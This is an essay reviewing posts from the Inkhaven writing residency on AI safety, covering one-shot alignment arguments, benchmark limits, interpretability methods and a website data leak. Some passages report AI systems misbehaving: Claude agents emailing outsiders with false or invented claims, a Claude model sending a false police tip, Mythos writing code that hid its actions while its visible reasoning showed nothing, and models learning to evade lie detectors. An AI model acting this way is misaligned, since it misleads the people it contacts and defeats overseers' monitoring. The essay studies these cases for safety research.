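"Where I Am Donating in 2025" was a much bigger project than a normal daily post. Dickens later said the decision had taken him 200 hours. As a shortcut, he had treated matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety, as a sign of which groups the fund most wanted others to support. A commenter pointed out that applicants choose whether to receive part of their grant as matching money, so it is not an endorsement, and Dickens corrected the passage.

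His post from the previous day helps explain his interest in politics. He argued that even if someone solves alignment, other problems with advanced AI will remain, and research won't solve them. In August 2026 he still favoured a pause in frontier AI development. A month later he was less comfortable with the idea, and thought people would probably end a pause too early and everyone would die.

### Knowing whether alignment is a one-shot problem

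Linch Zhang's reading list refers to Dickens's main alignment post as "AI alignment is a meta-one-shot". The full title, "Knowing Whether AI Alignment Is a One-Shot Problem Is a One-Shot Problem", contains most of the argument. A one-shot problem is one that people have to solve at the first attempt. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. When an AI first becomes capable enough to take over, a failure of alignment might be permanent, or people might be able to notice and repair it. Nobody knows which.
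2. Failures of weaker systems don't settle the matter, because people can recover from those in either case.
3. The only conclusive test is to build the more capable system.
4. If failure turns out to be permanent, nobody will be left to use the answer.

So anyone who plans to learn from mistakes has to predict correctly that the mistakes will be survivable. Simon Lermen had argued that there may be only one chance. Dickens's argument requires only that nobody can rule that possibility out.

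The second premise is the easiest to attack. Weaker systems can supply evidence, even though they can't settle the question. Researchers can give a model a realistic opportunity to escape its safeguards in a contained setting, and see whether the safeguards hold and whether anyone notices. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's optimism relies on such evidence accumulating as models improve. Dickens could answer that a model may behave differently when the opportunity is real, but then the disagreement is about how informative the tests are.

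The conclusion also doesn't account for probability. The same four steps would apply to any technology with some chance of ending the world, even one in a billion. They show that we should act before we are certain, but how much we should give up to avoid the risk depends on how likely permanent failure is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI defends the one-shot view with an analogy in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Engineers can send software updates to a space probe, but they can't physically repair it, and the antenna that receives the updates may be the part that breaks. Monitoring an AI could fail in the same way if the AI can interfere with the monitor. One reader replied that analogies like this show only that alignment *could* be extremely hard, which is a much milder claim than Yudkowsky's usual one but is enough for Dickens's purposes.

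### What the agents in the AI Village told people

Shoshannah Tekofsky's "What Do We Tell the Humans?", from 21 November, examines emails that the agents in the AI Village wrote to outsiders. Over two weeks, four Claude models wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote their projects. Most of the emails contained factual errors, hallucinations or possibly lies, depending on how one defines those terms. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so few of the emails did any harm.

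The setting makes these results more informative than the PDF experiment in the debate over Garriga-Alonso's post. Nobody had written a scenario to tempt the agents into deception. They had a goal, a way of contacting strangers and very little supervision, which is roughly how a business might use them. But we can't use the emails to estimate how often agents make things up in general. They came from one company's models working on a couple of projects. The agents also read each other's messages, so one invented fact could turn up in dozens of emails, and three hundred emails may contain far fewer than three hundred independent mistakes.

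The post reached 56 karma, about four times that month's median for posts from outside the residency, and had no comments on the day it appeared. The problem has continued beyond the models the post discussed. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in the same way when it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, though this time the message was delivered.

### Benson-Tilsen on text without an author

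Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objected to machine-written text even when it is accurate. In "LLM-generated text is not testimony", published on the first day of the residency, he argued that readers care about the mind behind the words as well as the words. Someone who makes a claim has usually seen or thought something that led to it. Readers can ask what that was, and can trust the person less if the claim turns out to be wrong. He thought that language models, as of 2025, had no such mind behind their text. He concluded that people shouldn't share or treat that text as if a person had written it.

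An obvious reply is that a person can check a model's text, agree with it and take responsibility for it, as a minister does with a speechwriter's draft. That person does seem to be responsible for the text, but readers may learn less from its wording. When people choose their own phrases and decide which claims to hedge, readers learn something about what they believe and how strongly. Someone who approves a finished draft has made far fewer of those choices. The essay is more convincing about arguments and personal reports than about translations or summaries of public documents, which readers can check against the original.

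The post also divided people more than most posts do. It had 109 karma and 90 comments, while Benson-Tilsen's advice to alignment researchers later that month had 130 karma and 10 comments. Ozy Brennan sided fully with Benson-Tilsen in *Inkhaven Blog Recommendations*.

### Few forecasts

The first cohort argued constantly about what AI would do but seldom gave a date or a probability, so very few of their posts can now be scored as forecasts. Dickens came close to a forecast two weeks before the residency began, when he wrote that he was pretty sure the next generation of language models would be safe but that the risk was still worth worrying about. Several generations have since appeared without a catastrophe, as he expected, but that would also be the most likely outcome if each had carried a risk of several per cent.

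The Loop (2025), a magazine made at Inkhaven, printed a joke forecast by Lucie Philippon, who warned that the average length of residents' posts had fallen every day. If the trend continued in a straight line, every resident would miss the 500-word minimum on 9 November and write a negative number of words from the 14th. Philippon cited "predictions of prediction markets" for a 25% chance that Ben Pace would let everyone try again. Everyone finished. The joke relies on fitting a straight line to a week of data without accounting for the minimum, which put a floor under the word count.

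In the same issue, Alice Liu tested a claim from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that knowing how an AI was trained won't tell us what it will want. The book argues that aliens who studied human evolution might conclude that we would love bear fat with honey and salt, and would never think of ice cream. Liu served rendered bear fat at Lighthaven. Six people filled in her survey, and none rated it below 7 out of 10. Two preferred it to ice cream and a third gave both a 10. Liu concluded that the aliens had understood us slightly better than Yudkowsky allowed, but that his point mostly stood, since shops sell ice cream and hardly anyone eats bear fat. It is easier to predict what a system would enjoy if offered it than what it will choose to make.

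## The 2026 cohorts and the dispute over quality

Lawrence Chan, Benjamin Sturgeon and a resident who blogs as Smitty wrote about Anthropic's newest models in April 2026, during the second cohort. Chan asked how anyone could still show that such models weren't dangerous. Sturgeon asked whether researchers outside the AI companies could still help make the models safe. Smitty worked out how the public had learned about one of the models before Anthropic announced it.

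### Chan on tests that models can still fail

AI companies justify releasing a model partly with evidence of an upper bound on its abilities, meaning that they fall short of some dangerous level. A test provides an upper bound only if the model fails it. If a model can't break into a simple computer network, even when testers have tried to elicit its best performance, it probably can't break into a well-defended one. If it does break in, the test shows only that it is at least that capable. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI capabilities* (2026), Chan argued that models were passing so many tests that few could still provide an upper bound.

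His main example came from METR, which tests models on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It then estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of the tasks. METR's best estimate of the model's time horizon was 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. The model failed so few of the long tasks that METR couldn't tell where its success rate would drop.

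Anthropic had the same problem with Opus 4.6. Its tests could no longer show that the model fell short of ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that includes the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. So Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do this, and they said no. They may well have been right, but as Chan pointed out, outsiders have reason to distrust a company's survey of its own staff.

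Harder tests are possible but expensive. Chan considered having METR add 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the design work. By the time the tasks were ready, models might already be able to do them.

Chan thought that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. Almost nothing the first cohort wrote made a forecast with a date.

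A later result on hacking fits the forecast. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that the models attack. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that both models took over the network unaided in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done this, so for a while the range did supply an upper bound on models' hacking ability. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into a company that was actively defending its network, though the institute's hardest range can no longer rule that out.

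Models still fail some tests of research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Such a shortfall can still put an upper bound on what models can do, in work fairly close to what Anthropic had asked its 16 researchers about. However, Epoch had to grade the work by hand, and a score of 82% leaves little room to measure further improvement. If the best models still fall short on these tasks in mid-2027, Chan's forecast will have been too pessimistic, at least about automated research.

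Epoch's staff were already less gloomy than Chan about benchmarks in general. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one of them described the present as almost a golden age of benchmarking, because there is more to find out about a capable model than about a weak one. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests that long runs of card games and very long software projects could still be hard enough to be useful. I don't think this conflicts with Chan's argument, since a benchmark can rank the leading models well without showing how much more the best of them could do.

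Readers of the post suggested testing models on unsolved problems. Each problem works only once, because its solution may end up in the training data, but several models can attempt it at the same time. This is a good way to compare models, though it doesn't provide much of an upper bound, because people have failed at the same problems.

Chan also considered replacing benchmarks with other kinds of evidence. Researchers can measure how much a model helps people with real work, but such studies take months, and by then there is a newer model. Forecasters can estimate what models are able to do, but may know too little about those models. He suggested giving outside auditors access to a company's internal information, but wrote that attempts at this were still early and would help only if the public trusted the auditors.

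Chan ended with a problem that better tests wouldn't fix. Looking for an upper bound assumes that the models aren't dangerous yet, and at some point an accurate measurement will show that they are. He didn't know what people should do then, but thought they should stop treating the question as hypothetical.

### Sturgeon on research from outside the companies

Sturgeon was feeling hopeless that month about his own field, technical safety research, and wondered whether it still had any point, particularly for people outside AI companies. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release (Fortune, 2026). Reading the model's system card, Anthropic's long report on its abilities and behaviour, made him more optimistic. He discussed the resulting essay with Ben Pace in *Contributing to Technical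 Research in the AI Safety End Game* (2026).

He argues that some of the most useful methods in the system card were only a few months old, and that people outside Anthropic had helped develop them. One of these methods is the activation verbaliser, which turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In one case, Mythos wrote code that hid what it had been doing, but its chain of thought contained nothing about hiding. When researchers applied the verbaliser to the model's activity as it wrote the code, they got phrases about avoiding suspicion and cleaning up to avoid detection.

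This is a problem for Adrià Garriga-Alonso's argument in November that a model inclined to take over would probably leave some trace in its visible reasoning. Mythos was only hiding its actions during a test, but its visible reasoning showed no trace of this.

Sturgeon knew Adam Karvonen, who worked on the verbaliser, from the MATS training programme. Whenever they talked, Karvonen had dropped one idea and was trying a completely different one. Sturgeon concluded that the discovery could easily not have happened, and that other people could do similar work.

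Another method tracks emotions by comparing pairs of sentences that differ only in emotional content, such as a sentence about somebody watching sadly as a child is driven away and the same sentence without "sadly". Researchers record the model's internal activity for both and subtract one from the other. Over many pairs, this gives a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to sadness, and adding it to the activity makes the model's output sadder. Anna Soligo worked on this in a fellowship run by Anthropic, and a group inside the company arrived at it independently.

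These examples support a narrower claim than Sturgeon's title suggests. Soligo was on Anthropic's programme, and Sturgeon thought the company had adopted the verbaliser quickly partly because Karvonen had started collaborating with its staff. The second group working on emotions also suggests that Anthropic would have had that method anyway. Sturgeon replied that researchers at the companies read good outside papers as soon as they appear, whether or not they collaborate with the authors. He admitted that outsiders mostly can't see which work gets used.

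Pace was less confident that outsiders could have much influence if they first had to show something as blatant as a model hiding evidence of what it had done. He asked what Anthropic had done about the finding. Sturgeon first answered that Anthropic hadn't released the model, but that restriction was about security, so it is weak evidence that the finding changed anything.

They also discussed whether developers could use the verbaliser to remove deception. Training could instead teach a model to evade the detector, as some models did in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments. Sturgeon thought this less likely here, because developers wouldn't reward the model directly for a clean reading. They would look for deceptive thoughts, do more general alignment training, and look again. That probably reduces the pressure to evade the detector. But developers who repeat the process until the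 readings are clean are still selecting for models that pass, and some of those could pass because the verbaliser misses their deception.

### How the Mythos draft became public

The public first heard about Mythos from a draft announcement that leaked in March. Fortune (2026), which obtained the draft, reported that it described a new tier of model, larger and more capable than Anthropic's existing ones. *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* (2026) explains Smitty's investigation into whether the leak was real.

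Anthropic keeps the text of its website in Sanity, a commercial content management system that by default lets anyone request a project's published documents without logging in. Anthropic's site didn't need this feature, but nobody had switched it off. Smitty found the project's identifier in the address of an image on the site and asked Claude to send requests, which returned the underlying content.

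According to Smitty, someone at Anthropic published the draft in Sanity without setting up a web page to show it. Visitors to the site couldn't see it, but anyone watching the database could. The draft had been there since 13 March and leaked on the 26th.

Anthropic then deleted the draft, but Smitty could still read it. Sanity keeps old versions of documents, for a year by default on business accounts, and anyone who can read a document can also read its history. Smitty emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. and got a reply nine minutes later. By morning the company had turned off public access.

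Smitty tested the open database and the surviving old versions directly, so that part of the account is well supported. The explanation of how the first person found the draft is an informed guess. The leak exposed text about the model, not the model itself. In April, Anthropic was investigating a separate report that a group had gained access to Mythos Preview through a supplier. A security officer who spoke to Fortune wasn't surprised, since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access.

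### Whether the daily rule makes the writing worse

Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong reader who also writes about alignment, thought the first cohort had probably been bad for readers. He argued that people who have to publish when they aren't inspired will publish more uninspired posts. Many of these still got upvotes, some from Steiner himself, who had been upvoting posts by familiar names if the first paragraph was interesting. He thought this made karma a little less informative, and he would have preferred a post every other day. He acknowledged that he had seen only a small fraction of the output, mostly on LessWrong's front page.

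Someone asked whether a two-day deadline would help, or whether people would procrastinate and write half as many mediocre posts. Another reader strongly disagreed with Steiner and listed 16 posts from November as evidence that the forum had become livelier. A sceptic counted only three by residents. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that about half the list came from people taking part in some form, and the sceptic withdrew the objection. But Habryka's count included staff who had joined in for a week or three and a researcher who was posting daily of his own accord. They could stop when they ran out of things to say, unlike the people Steiner was complaining about.

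Some residents had similar doubts. Twelve days into the first cohort, Pace wrote in *8 Questions for the Future of Inkhaven* (2025) that people often cut an idea short to publish it, and that several fiction writers had switched to non-fiction because a story took them more than a day. He considered a "Weekhaven", with one post of at least 3,500 words each week. One resident later said they wrote well over half of their posts only because they had to publish something. Another, in *I Went To A Writing Retreat And All I Got Are These 30 Blogposts*, described writing without passion as "soullessly extruding words", and found that serious editing improved the result but didn't completely fix it.

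Editing was also hard to fit in. One resident, who often finished a first draft at night, had no time to show it to anyone and suggested a two-day cycle in which people write one post while others review their previous one.

Smitty's view was more mixed. In *Scattered thoughts on Inkhaven* (2026), Smitty calculated that someone who types 50 words a minute can produce the required 500 in ten minutes, so it isn't hard to meet the rule in name only. But the deadline helped Smitty, who had often gone days without getting anything done before Inkhaven. It also helped with AI safety research, which Smitty had tried to do alone in Montreal without getting very far. *Why I am writing 30 posts in 30 days*, by someone who had built up many unwritten ideas during a PhD, also reports a renewed desire to do research.

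The best argument for the daily rule is that it trains writers, and readers shouldn't expect practice to look like finished work. One commenter compared it to learning to throw a basketball far enough before worrying about the angle. Someone who usually never publishes may benefit from a month of publishing too much. This defence of the residency is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes most of Steiner's point, which was about readers' experience of the month.

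Vishal Prasad disputed that point when he announced the third cohort. He denied that much of the writing was slop and named pieces he had enjoyed by Jenn, Viv, Justin Kuiper, Aaron Gertler, Alec Thompson and others. For LessWrong readers, he pointed to posts by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Simon Lermen, Shoshannah Tekofsky and Garriga-Alonso, among others, as proof that strong thinkers can write valuable things quickly. A good example is Garriga-Alonso's post on alignment by default, a self-described rant that drew a long and detailed argument.

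Prasad's examples show that speed doesn't rule out quality, but Steiner had already agreed that some of the writing was good. The AI researchers on the list had also thought about their subjects for years, so only the writing itself was quick. The rule helps readers if it produces good posts that wouldn't otherwise exist, but not if it takes time away from better ones, as Sturgeon's experience suggests it does. He had spent about two months on his two most popular posts before he arrived, while those he put on LessWrong during the residency got perhaps 10 or 20 upvotes. Chan's daily posts were getting about 50, though Pace recalled that Chan was a little disappointed with them.

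Prasad wanted better and more ambitious writing from the third cohort, which is still running. He planned to run more workshops and bring in advisers from outside the rationalist community.

### The April ranking

Sean Herrington tried to measure quality with a language model. In *Getting Claude to rank the Inkhaven bloggers* (2026), he described showing Claude Opus 4.6 the title and first 4,000 characters of eight posts at a time. He asked it to rank each post by whether a typical rationalist would want to read more like it, and told it not to be generous.

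He combined the results with a Bradley-Terry model, which is similar to the rating system for chess players. Each post has a strength, and a post of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), so a post three times as strong as another should win three quarters of the time. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that best match Claude's choices. Herrington reported scores in standard deviations above or below the average. Smitty's post on the Mythos leak came fifth in the first version, with a score of +2.49. Herrington's own post was second at one stage, and he ran more comparisons to try to push it into first, but it fell to tenth.

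A few days later, he added error bars in *Ranking inkhaven bloggers*. Smitty's post now scored 2.35 ± 0.12 and came eighth, just ahead of one by Viv at 2.34 ± 0.12, a difference too small to rank one above the other. Chan's average as an author was 0.65 ± 0.16, which put him 13th, and Katja Grace came fourth with 1.51 ± 0.11.

The error bars show roughly how much a score might change if Claude made a fresh set of comparisons. They don't account for any difference between Claude's taste and that of human readers, or for any change in a post's quality after its first 4,000 characters. In November, Pace had also rejected a single scale of quality because the residents were attempting such different things.

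Herrington plotted the scores over time and jokingly concluded that nobody was getting any better. By then most residents had about 13 posts in the ranking, far too few to say much about any one person. If a writer's posts typically vary by one standard deviation, the estimated change over 13 daily posts has a standard error of about 0.9 standard deviations, so even a large improvement could be indistinguishable from noise. Averaging over 50 writers would reduce the standard error to about 0.13. A big improvement across the whole cohort would probably have shown up, but a modest one might not have.

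Even a flat average wouldn't show that the practice was useless. Residents may have used their best ideas first, and Sturgeon said he published later and later in the day as the month went on. Either could hide a gain in skill. The benefit might also appear only afterwards, when people have time to edit.

A commenter on *8 Questions for the Future of Inkhaven* had proposed a better test. The organisers would list the borderline applicants and later ask someone who didn't know which of them had attended to judge how their writing had developed.
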